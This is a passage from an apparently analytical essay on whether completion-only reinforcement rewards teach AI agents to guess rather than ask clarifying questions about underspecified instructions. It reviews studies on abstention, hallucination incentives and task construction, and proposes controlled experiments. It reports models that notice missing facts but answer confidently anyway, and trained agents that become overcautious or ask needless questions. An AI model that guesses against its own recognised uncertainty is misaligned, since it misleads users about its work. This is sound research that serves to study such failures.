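This averaging can help only if the better route can succeed during training. An agent can look up a policy with no user present, but asking a question can't lead to the right deletion unless somebody answers. The training tasks also have to vary in which field identifies a duplicate. If email is correct in 97% of them because the task writers usually think of duplicates that way, an answer raises the average score by only 0.03, even if real users mean account number half the time.

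The more an instruction leaves out, the less likely an agent is to guess everything correctly. With four independent choices, each with a 60% chance of a right guess, the agent gets all four right 13% of the time. But if nobody answers and a question ends the episode, guessing still has a higher expected reward than asking, which gets none.

### The argument from exam marking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related argument about models that state plausible falsehoods. It considers a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the answer, because abstaining always scores 0 and any answer with some chance of being right scores more than 0 on average. The paper lists requests for clarification among the responses that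 get no credit under this kind of grading.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the code-repair test SWE-bench, score answers as either right or wrong. A model can score higher on such a benchmark while making more mistakes. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so the incentive to guess can affect even a model that never trains on the benchmark.

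One proposed remedy is to give partial credit for abstaining and tell the model how much. If abstaining earns 0.75, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% confident. A penalty for each question sets a confidence threshold for guessing in the same way.

The argument that right-or-wrong marking favours guessing over saying "I don't know" applies to clarifying questions only when nobody will answer them. When a user will answer, a question can get the agent the information it needs to finish the job, which saying "I don't know" does not. If asking also carries no penalty, right-or-wrong marking rewards it.

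Kalai and colleagues also leave ambiguous requests out of their theory of errors. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones. The mistake depends on something outside the prompt, as it does with the duplicate customers. But their proof about marking still applies, because it holds whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept. An agent that doesn't know what its user meant is uncertain about exactly this, since one possible grader accepts a match by email and the other accepts a match by account number.

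### From the score to a habit

The argument so far shows only which behaviour earns the most reward. Concluding that completion rewards produce agents that guess when they work for real users also requires assuming that training tasks leave out information, that models sometimes ask questions during training, and that what they learn carries over to settings with a user.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the training tasks leave something out, because developers rarely publish them. Even tasks that are meant to be complete can have accidental gaps. For example, a hidden test may require a particular file name that isn't in the instruction, so only the attempts that happen to choose that name pass. GRPO provides no training signal from a task when every attempt fails, so the model is influenced only by gaps that a guess can sometimes fill.

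If the tasks really are complete, training doesn't reward guesses about what the user meant. It only fails to give the model any experience of a question helping. The resulting agent might behave much like one trained on tasks with accidental gaps, but the remedy would be different. Developers could start by repairing accidental gaps. If the tasks were already complete, they would have to add incomplete ones and provide someone for the agent to ask.

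The model also has to ask sometimes during training, because GRPO can only raise or lower the probability of something the model has tried. If it asks in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a question. If it asks in 0.1% of attempts, fewer than 1% do. A model that starts with a habit of asking, perhaps from earlier training on conversations, will ask many questions that fail, and it has more to unlearn than a model that never asks.

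Training can also make an agent less likely to ask even if it never tries asking. The probabilities of its possible next actions add up to one, so when training makes a common guess more likely, it tends to make the other actions, including asking, less likely.

Studies of mathematical reasoning suggest that training on checkable answers generally works against rare behaviour. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), this training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write, and correct solutions that start out unlikely often become less likely. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives an example using puzzles about counting legs. The trained model solved 28% of them on its first attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. But with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the original solved 40% and the trained model only 30%, so training had made some rare successes even rarer.

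*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the points in a text where training changed the model most. Under one training method, only about 5% of the words that became the model's first choice there had started with a probability below 1%, and under another almost none had. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that punishing a rare choice can concentrate probability further on the model's favourites, so it may not help the other rare choices. If clarifying questions behave like rare mathematical steps, punishing a failed question may strengthen the agent's usual guess.

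The less often a model asks questions, the fewer chances a completion reward has to punish them directly, so direct punishment explains less of the model's guessing. Adding a simulated user may also not be enough to teach such a model to ask, since it might almost never discover that an answer helps. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can lead agents to ask useful questions consistently.

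Some direct evidence supports the remaining claim, that the habit carries over. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement training could cut a model's refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, found that training on complete problems made two Qwen models worse at responding to incomplete ones, though a Llama model that had been very poor at it to begin with improved slightly. These experiments show that the effects of training can spread from complete problems to incomplete ones. Neither gave the model a user or tools, so they don't show that the effects also spread to a setting where somebody would answer the model's questions.

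*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with a simulated user and a reward that checked only the final database. When the user's "yes" failed to reach the agent, the trained agent usually went ahead, while the untrained one usually asked again. These questions were requests for confirmation, which a reward based only on the final database gives the agent little reason to make. The result shows that having a user to ask during training doesn't preserve every kind of question, but it doesn't show what happens to questions about missing facts.

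### Agents that ask only when someone is there

The most serious objection is that guessing may be right in training and do no harm afterwards. The model's actions depend on its whole context, including the list of tools and any sign of a user, so it could learn to guess when it has no ask tool and still ask when it has one. People easily make this kind of distinction. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam and later works in a hospital doesn't usually guess which patient an unclear instruction refers to.

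Kalai and colleagues rely on the same ability when they propose stating the marking scheme in each question. They argue that a reliable model can guess when the instructions call for it and abstain when they don't. On this view, completion rewards teach agents how to work alone, and the rest of their training determines whether they ask questions when a user is present.

Training without a user can't select between "never ask" and "never ask when there is nobody to answer", because both produce the same actions in every training episode and so get the same scores. Which one the model adopts depends on what it learned earlier and on how training happens to generalise. Mixing in other cases can help the model learn the difference. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, they restored much of the model's willingness to refuse, with little loss of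 accuracy on the rest.

Current agents don't reliably ask questions even when they can. Trinh and colleagues gave four leading models incomplete programming and database tasks, along with a tool for asking questions, and found that the models seldom used it well enough to finish. But this doesn't show that completion rewards were responsible. The models may never have been good at asking, or they may have failed to notice that anything was missing. Comparing finished models can't distinguish these explanations, because their developers trained them on different data and for many purposes.

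A before-and-after experiment could test whether training with completion rewards and no user makes a model ask less. A developer would save a copy of a model that already asks fairly often, then train the original this way. Both versions would then attempt the same tasks with missing facts, once with an ask tool and a user who answers, and once with neither. Only the user should know the missing facts. Otherwise, the trained version might ask less because it had become better at finding things out.

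Suppose the original model asks in 40% of the incomplete tasks when a user is available. If the trained version asks in 10% of them, the habit of not asking has carried over to tasks where a user could answer. If it still asks in about 40%, and has stopped asking only when nobody can answer, it has learned to tell the two settings apart.

The developer would also need to train a second version on the same tasks, for the same number of steps, with a user who answered its questions. If both trained versions asked fewer questions, the cause would probably be something else about the training, such as practice at long tasks. Ideally, the developer would also repeat the experiment with an ask tool that is present during training but never gets an answer. An agent that learns to tell settings apart by their tools should keep asking if the tool was missing in training, but it may stop if it learned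 that the tool was useless.

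## What experiments show about training and how often agents ask

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing how rewards affect asking. They trained the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS with several rewards and gave it a simulated user to question. In the coding tasks, the model read a bug report and listed the functions that needed changing. In the research tasks, it searched a collection of documents for the answer to a difficult question.

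The original instructions were complete, so a language model rewrote each one to keep the goal but drop the details. GPT-5-Nano simulated the user and answered questions using the original instruction. Each simulated user also had a preference about questions, such as short questions, only multiple choice, or no questions at all. Training used 12 preferences, and testing added eight more, including one for a joke in every question.

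After each question, the simulated user graded how much effort the answer took. The effort was low if the answer was in the original instruction, medium if the user couldn't answer, and high if a real user would have had to look something up, for example by reading the code. The full reward had three parts:

reward = task score + question score + preference score

The question score added 0.05 if every question was low-effort, and deducted 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference score added 0.05 if the agent fully respected the user's preference, and otherwise deducted an amount that depended on the preference. The training formula limited the total to between 0 and 1, so bonuses couldn't raise a perfect task score and deductions couldn't lower a score of zero. The deductions mattered most when an agent succeeded but bothered the user along the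 way.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the extra scores. The table shows the results for 488 coding tasks and 100 research tasks, all with incomplete instructions.

| Reward in training | Code: task | Code: proactivity | Code: preferences | Research: task | Research: proactivity | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
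| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| Task and questions | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |

Training on the task score alone made the agent much better at the tasks and much worse at following users' preferences. Its proactivity score changed little, falling 1.25 points on code and rising 2 on research. Sun and colleagues conclude that training only for task success harms interaction. The preference scores support this, but the reported proactivity scores don't.

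Proactivity here is the share of sessions that put little burden on the user, not the ask rate. A session fails if any question takes the user medium or high effort to answer, or if the agent gives a wrong solution without asking anything. The score could therefore stay the same if an agent stopped asking but guessed better, or if it asked twice as often but chose worse questions. The preference score doesn't measure the ask rate either, because it covers only sessions with at least one question.

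The agent trained only on the task score could also ask a user questions throughout without penalty, so its results can't show what training does when there is nobody to ask.

### More questions, and worse ones

Without the question score, the agent increasingly asked questions that the user couldn't answer or would have had to research. Its coding score was about three points lower than with the full reward. Sun and colleagues call this agent lazy because it relied on the user for work it could have done itself. A reward with no penalty for asking would probably encourage this.

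The preference score may have contributed too, since this version still trained with it. Under the reward functions that Sun and colleagues list, an agent whose user liked to be asked at least three questions lost a full point for each question short of three, and an agent whose user wanted no questions lost a point for asking any. Some of the change in how often the agent asked may therefore be a direct response to these penalties.

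With the full reward, the agent became more selective about when to ask. Its ask rate on incomplete instructions rose from 50% to 100% for code and from 51% to 85% for research, while its ask rate on complete instructions stayed low. The average number of questions per coding session rose from 0.5 to 1.2. Questions the user couldn't answer became more common early in training and then less common, so the agent seems to have learned to ask more often before it learned which questions the user could answer.

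This is good evidence that training can make an agent ask more often without making it ask every time. It is weaker evidence that the agent worked out what information was missing, because a language model had rewritten all the incomplete instructions in more general terms, and the agent might have learned to recognise that style.

The habit of asking carried over to a harder task, in which the agent had to repair the code as well as find the right functions. On incomplete instructions, questions rose from about 0.1 to 1.8 per session, and the success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On complete instructions, the success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%, which may be due to chance.

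Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. They rated it 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems and the starting model solved 70%, so people seem to have liked the questions more than they benefited from them. Some participants complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that kept asking for details they didn't have. The trained agent also asked these people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, although such questions had been rare with the simulated user.

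The choice of simulated user also affects the measurements. When other language models played the user, the fully trained agent's coding score varied by less than four points, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.85 to 89.45. Because the proactivity score depends so much on which model answers and grades the questions, a change of one or two points in it means little.

Two further versions trained without a user, one on complete instructions and one on incomplete ones. These are the agents needed to find out whether training alone discourages asking, but nobody gave them an ask tool afterwards to see whether they would use it. Sun and colleagues report only how well they found the right functions. The scores were 64.50 with complete instructions and 44.11 with incomplete ones. The paper's introduction instead presents 64.50 as the result of letting the agent ask, so one of the two descriptions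 is probably wrong.

### Copying examples with and without questions

Suppose someone says their living room is six metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles they need. The answer depends on the width, which they haven't mentioned. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) put this question to several reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini asked for the width. DeepSeek R1 answered 10, enough for a single row, and Qwen3 assumed the room was square and answered 100.

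The CRITIC-math dataset contains ordinary mathematics problems from which either the goal or one necessary fact has been removed. DeepSeek R1 rewrote the problems and checked that each was incomplete. Human reviewers looked at 128 of them and disagreed with its assessment on five.

Five then-leading reasoning models asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases when given only an incomplete problem. Explicitly instructing them to ask if necessary raised this to about 50%. They rarely asked questions about complete problems. When they asked about incomplete ones, at least 85% of their questions addressed the missing information.

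The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without any chat training, on responses written by DeepSeek R1. These were correct solutions to complete problems and clarifying questions about incomplete ones. One version was trained on both kinds of response, one only on solutions and one only on questions. The table gives each version's results on the easier of two test sets.

| Training examples | Asks when a fact is missing | Asks when the goal is missing | Asks when nothing is missing | Complete problems solved |
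|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and incomplete | 78.42% | 94.87% | 4.12% | 73.39% |
| Complete only | 0.53% | 0% | 0% | 73.25% |
| Incomplete only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The training examples almost entirely determined whether the model asked questions. The version trained only on solutions almost never asked, even though its prompt invited it to. Its training prompts had included the same invitation, but none of the example responses asked a question. The version trained only on questions asked about every problem and solved none. The version trained on both could usually tell complete problems from incomplete ones, and it solved as many complete problems as the version trained only on solutions. On harder problems, however, it asked for clarification on 13% of the complete ones.

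This is imitation training, in which the model learns to reproduce the responses it is given and nobody scores its own attempts. Each solution it copies makes solving more likely and asking less likely. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a complete problem that every attempt solves doesn't change the model. A developer therefore can't use the fall to 0.53% to estimate the effect of a completion reward. Huang and colleagues also don't report how often the model asked before any fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much each of the three kinds of training increased or reduced asking.

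Their experiment involved no conversation either. A question ended the exchange, and the model never had to use an answer.

When the model also learned to copy DeepSeek R1's reasoning, it solved more of the complete problems (80.83%) but asked less often. Its ask rate fell from 78.42% to 57.37% when a fact was missing and from 94.87% to 62.82% when the goal was missing. Every incomplete example in its training still ended in a question, so the extra reasoning seems to have given the model more opportunity to arrive at an answer instead of asking.

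### Reasoning training and the willingness to say "I can't tell"

There is more evidence on abstention, which in these studies includes asking for a missing fact as well as saying "I don't know".

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, because they are incomplete, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most heavily. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao) found that reinforcement training can remove most of a model's refusals on unanswerable problems. This is stronger evidence about the cause because it compares a model before and after a known training procedure.

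Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared the reasoning and ordinary instruction-following versions of six models, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions did worse on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, while the instruction-following versions generally did better on them. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, but their comparison has the same weakness as other studies of finished models.

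The two versions of a model can differ in much more than reinforcement learning, though. One of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek's version of Llama, learned by imitating a larger model's output. The researchers compared it with the Llama 3.1 model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, so any difference in abstention could come from the training examples, the developer's aims or the reasoning format.

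Their training experiment is more informative. They trained four reasoning models with GRPO on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the response was correct, and abstaining counted as correct when the question was unanswerable. The models became better at abstaining, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about two percentage points. So rewarding only the outcome doesn't have to make a model less willing to abstain. The effect depends on whether training includes questions where abstaining earns the reward.

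The same is probably true of asking, except that a clarifying question can lead to a completion reward only if somebody answers it.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that doesn't ask may not have noticed that information was missing. Huang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus wrote when they answered incomplete problems.

In 19 to 28% of cases where a fact was missing, the model explicitly recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask. In one, it wrote "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and drafted a question, but then gave an answer instead. In 74 to 81% of cases, it assumed a value for the missing fact or tried several.

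When the goal was missing, the models almost never considered asking for it, and in about 95% or more of cases they invented one. One test item was reduced to the sentence "The problem must be solved without the use of a calculator." DeepSeek R1 made up a triangle, gave its corners coordinates and correctly calculated its area.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally notice what is missing but can't ask about it. Their figures support this for some missing facts. When goals are missing, the models usually seem not to notice, so they would need a different kind of training. The figures may understate how often models noticed, because the researchers examined only the first ten steps of longer reasoning.

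*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often models recognise that a question is incomplete and how often they abstain from answering it. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recognised that something was missing in 45.3% of incomplete questions but abstained on only 18.6%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model recognised the gap in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both models therefore answered about 60% of the questions they had recognised as incomplete. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

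Gu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward abstaining on incomplete questions and penalise it on complete ones. The abstention rate on incomplete questions rose to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and 63.6% for the Qwen model. A stricter method made the models state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it wasn't. They then abstained on more than 99% of the incomplete questions they recognised. But they also became too cautious, answering only 92.4% and 94.7% of complete questions, while the original models had answered all of them.

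An agent can have a low ask rate because it doesn't notice gaps in its instructions, or because it notices them and guesses anyway. In the first case it needs practice at finding gaps. In the second, more practice may not change its behaviour, and it needs a reason to ask instead of guessing.

### Repeating an answer after the user rejects it

Training on single answers can also affect how a model responds to a user later in a conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, giving it one attempt at each and rewarding right answers. They then tested it with up to five attempts per problem, telling it to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it never solved, the model gave the same answer all five times.

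They also compared published models before and after reinforcement training, and the share of different answers fell every time. It dropped from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 57.6% to 51.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The size of the drop depended on the training method as well as the model.

The models may have repeated themselves without having learned to ignore people. Reinforcement training tends to concentrate a model's probability on its most likely answers, which by itself produces more repetition. Suppose a model ignores the feedback and chooses between two wrong answers. If it gives one of them 60% of the time, the chance of five identical answers is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. If training raises that 60% to 90%, the chance rises to about 59%.

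"Try again" also conveys only that the answer was wrong. A model that repeats itself after that message might still make good use of a reply that supplies the missing fact, such as "match by account number". The experiment is therefore better evidence of a model's flexibility than of its willingness to ask. It does suggest that an agent could need practice at using replies, because asking is useless if the agent ignores the answer. When Liu and colleagues trained with several attempts per problem, success over multiple turns improved by up to 14%.

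### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

Agents also guess when they could easily find out more on their own. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in visual puzzles and simulated kitchens, using three models that take both images and text. In one puzzle, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent can either lift a cup or give its answer. After lifting two cups without finding the object, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but lifting one more would show where the object is.

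The researchers told the agents to answer only once the evidence identified the right option, and to list the answers that were still possible before each action. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still contained several answers, untrained agents gave a final answer 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Training with GRPO on a reward for the final answer did not reduce how often the three models answered too early. The share of episodes that ended this way rose from 69.0% to 72.0% for the first model, from 86.3% to 88.6% for the second, and from 84.5% to 84.7% for the third.

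This is weak evidence that the reward taught the agents to guess. They were already answering early before training, which barely changed how often they did so. Success on the training tasks didn't improve over 50 updates either, and by the end, between 18.8% and 53.1% of the groups contained no successful attempt, so the model learned nothing from them. Successful training might have made early answers more or less common. The GRPO agents also didn't write down their beliefs, so nobody can tell whether their early answers contradicted those beliefs.

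Sin and colleagues then rewarded each action according to the evidence available at the time. The simulator has the rules of the puzzle, so it can calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. With two cups left, naming either one incurs a large penalty, even if the guess is right, while lifting another cup incurs almost no penalty. Training with this reward raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the untrained models, across three models and three benchmarks. The agents now answered on only 0.1 to 2.2% of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and their own list contained several possibilities.

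The training mainly changed whether the agents acted on the lists they had written, and did not make the lists consistently more accurate. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that recognising a gap and acting on it are separate skills. For two of the three models, the share of episodes that ended without any answer also rose, from about 1% to about 9%.

Deciding whether to ask a user is harder than deciding whether to lift a cup, because a user may be busy or may not know the answer, while lifting the cup bothers nobody and always reveals what is underneath. Still, if agents guess even when looking is this easy, giving them an ask tool is unlikely to be enough to make them use it.

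### Other reasons an agent might not ask

An agent that rarely asks questions may have learned the habit before any reinforcement learning. Developers usually begin by training a model on example responses, and if few of those examples contain questions, the model will rarely ask them either. Huang and colleagues trained one model only on solutions, without a completion reward, and it still almost never asked.

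Human ratings could have the same effect. Many developers train models on people's judgements of single replies. Someone who compares a finished answer with a clarifying question doesn't see the better answer that the question might have led to, so they may well prefer the finished answer. Training on such preferences would then favour guessing, even if the model never attempted an agent's task.

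An agent may also ask less because it has become better at finding things out for itself, which is an improvement.

Imitation has the most direct experimental support of these explanations, because Huang and colleagues changed only the examples and measured how often the model asked. The evidence on completion rewards is less direct. Experiments on abstention show that reinforcement training on answerable problems can make a model less likely to abstain, and that adding problems where abstaining is correct can reverse this. It is reasonable to guess that the same happens with questions to a user who would answer them, but these experiments don't test that.

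### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies trains the same model with and without a user who answers, and then gives both versions the same chance to ask. A developer could do this with three copies of one model that already asks fairly often, all trained for the same number of steps on the same underlying tasks:

| Copy | Instructions in training | User in training |
|---|---|---|
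| Complete, alone | Complete | None |
| Incomplete, alone | One necessary fact removed | None |
| Incomplete, with user | One necessary fact removed | Answers questions correctly |

All three copies would receive the same reward, a score for finishing the task correctly, with no bonus or penalty for questions. Sun and colleagues' full method changed the reward and the user's preferences together, so it is hard to say what caused the rise in asking. In this experiment, the two copies trained on incomplete instructions would differ only in whether somebody answered their questions.

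After training, the developer would give the starting model and all three copies the same ask tool and the same user. The test tasks would come in pairs that differ by one fact, which the instruction includes in one version and only the user knows in the other. The useful measure is the difference between the two ask rates:

selectivity = ask rate on incomplete tasks − ask rate on complete tasks

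Suppose the starting model asks questions on 40% of incomplete tasks and 10% of complete ones, so its selectivity is 30 points. If the copy trained on incomplete instructions without a user then asks on 12% and 2%, its selectivity has fallen to 10 points, and most of the questions it stopped asking were ones it needed. If the copy trained with a user asks on 70% and 45%, its selectivity is 25 points. It asks far more often than the starting model but is slightly worse at choosing when to ask, which is a real risk when questions carry no penalty.

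The copy trained on complete instructions helps identify the cause. If both copies trained alone lose the habit of asking to the same extent, lack of practice is a likely explanation. If only the copy trained on incomplete instructions loses it, rewarded guesses are the more likely cause.

The copies may also differ in ability. The one with a user will finish more of the tasks that have incomplete instructions, so it will have more successes to learn from. Comparing all the copies on tasks with complete instructions would show whether one has simply become better at the work. The developer could also have each copy list what is missing from an instruction before it acts. If a copy lists the gaps as reliably as the starting model but asks about fewer of them, training has changed how it responds to gaps but not its ability to notice them.

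With 500 pairs of tasks, an ask rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points between copies would be easy to detect. But more test tasks can't correct for an unusual training run. When Sin and colleagues trained one model three times with small changes to the settings, its accuracy varied by up to 4%. So the developer should train each copy several times and check that the difference in asking appears in most of the runs.

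Sun and colleagues have already trained agents similar to two of these copies. One was trained on incomplete instructions with no user, and the other was trained with a user and rewarded only for the task. A first test could give both agents the ask tool on the complete and incomplete versions of the 488 coding tasks, which would require no new training.

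## Building tasks with missing information and a simulated user to ask

Both this experiment and any training meant to teach an agent when to ask need tasks where known information is missing and a user can supply it. The easiest way to make such a task is to start with a complete, automatically checkable one and remove information from the instruction.

A developer can start with the task "delete customer records that share an email address, keeping the oldest", remove "that share an email address" from the instruction, and give that detail to a simulated user. The check on the final database stays the same. A second version can use the same shortened instruction, but with a simulated user who means records that share an account number and a check that expects a different final database. An agent that always makes the same guess then passes only one of the two versions.

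Only the user should know the removed fact. If a policy document in the company's files still defines what counts as a duplicate, the task tests whether the agent reads the files.

### Removing a fact

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated this process. They turned complete tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, the same three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used, into 285 incomplete ones. A language model first lists the pieces of information in an instruction and sorts them into the same four kinds as in that study:

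| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example of an incomplete request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary" (of what, and for whom?) |
| Constraint | A rule, limit or method | "List top customers" (by revenue or by count?) |
| Input | Where the data is | "Use the latest dataset" (which one?) |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team" (which team?) |

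The model also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they determine which pieces to remove first:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output file's name scores 1 if a wrong name fails the check, because the agent cannot discover the right one. An input file's name scores 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.

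The model then deletes the piece or replaces it with a vague or generic phrase. This step easily goes wrong. In one office task, the user wants a spreadsheet's header cells in an exact shade of sky blue and all values horizontally centred. Deletion left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which no person would write. An agent trained on such sentences could learn to ask whenever the text looks damaged. The generic version replaces the shade with "an appropriate color", which seems to leave the choice to the agent. If the check still requires one exact shade, training will teach the agent to ask about choices that users have delegated.

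In shortened versions of the TheAgentCompany tasks, vague phrases caused the most failures. Gemini 3 Flash failed every attempt at 185 of the 229 tasks with vague phrases (81%), compared with 164 of the 233 with deletions (70%). Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages the agent to make a confident assumption, while a deletion may make it obvious that something is missing. Their final 285 tasks use deletion, with one or two pieces of information missing from each.

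### Confirming that the gap matters

A language model can misjudge which facts matter, so Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each shortened task three times with no user to ask. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign gaps.

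Sometimes all the attempts fail the original check in the same way because the shortened instruction is a complete request for something else. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users". The researchers use a language model to look for these cases, which they then discard.

Three attempts are too few to classify a gap reliably. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time without the missing fact still has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, but only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. The classification also depends on the agent. Without the missing facts, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. Developers should therefore classify gaps using the model they are about to train.

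Agents must also be able to complete the task when they have the missing fact, because otherwise their failure without it doesn't show that they needed it. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models had each solved at least once with the full instruction. Too few TheAgentCompany tasks met that standard, so the researchers accepted tasks from that benchmark if the models passed at least half of the checks on average.

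They then gave the agents an ask tool. The table shows pass@3, averaged across models:

| Benchmark | Full instruction | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with ask tool | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |

The last column is only approximate for SWE-Bench Pro and TheAgentCompany, where several incomplete tasks can come from the same original.

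On SWE-Bench Pro, the recovery was small mainly because most models rarely used the tool. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro asked in 11 to 12% of attempts. GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. But on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and gained only 6.5 points, so asking too rarely wasn't its main problem there.

Whether an agent with an ask tool recovers therefore depends on whether it asks, how well it asks and whether it can do the work. To test the task separately from the asking, a developer can put the missing fact in a user message and check whether the agent succeeds again.

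An outcome-critical task can also fail to teach anything if the model rarely asks, because all the attempts in a group may then fail.

### Keeping tasks where asking is unnecessary

The training set also needs complete tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on incomplete problems asked questions about every problem it was given.

The proportion of incomplete tasks matters most when the agent can't yet tell them from complete ones. In the customer example, an answer raises the expected result by 0.4 if the instruction is incomplete and by nothing if it is complete. If half the tasks are incomplete, asking every time gains an average of 0.2 per task, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for asking. If a fifth are incomplete, it gains only 0.08, so the agent does better by never asking. A developer can therefore change how often the agent asks by changing the proportion,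 without improving the agent's judgement.

Complete and incomplete tasks should look alike except for the missing information. Pu and colleagues' prompt warned agents that the task might be missing critical information. If such a warning appears only with incomplete tasks, the agent can learn to respond to the warning rather than to the missing information. It can also learn to respond to an ask tool or a style of instruction that appears only with incomplete tasks. Sun and colleagues' rewritten prompts have this weakness in their style. Tasks with benign gaps are useful because their instructions have also lost something, but the agent doesn't need to ask.

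In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding control into Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 is due back by 11:40, but the user knows that it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The user also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Tang and colleagues call this second fact a twin because it has the same form as the first but doesn't change the best plan.

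They calculate the value of each fact with an optimisation program. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The agent has to choose a single plan without knowing whether the fact holds, so the value is the lowest worst-case loss it can achieve:

value of a fact = minimum over plans of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

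This measure ignores how likely the fact is, unlike the expected value of perfect information, so it can overrate an improbable one. The result also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, and 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride is worth nothing by itself and 0.141 once the agent knows the others, so a developer who labels each fact in isolation would miss it.

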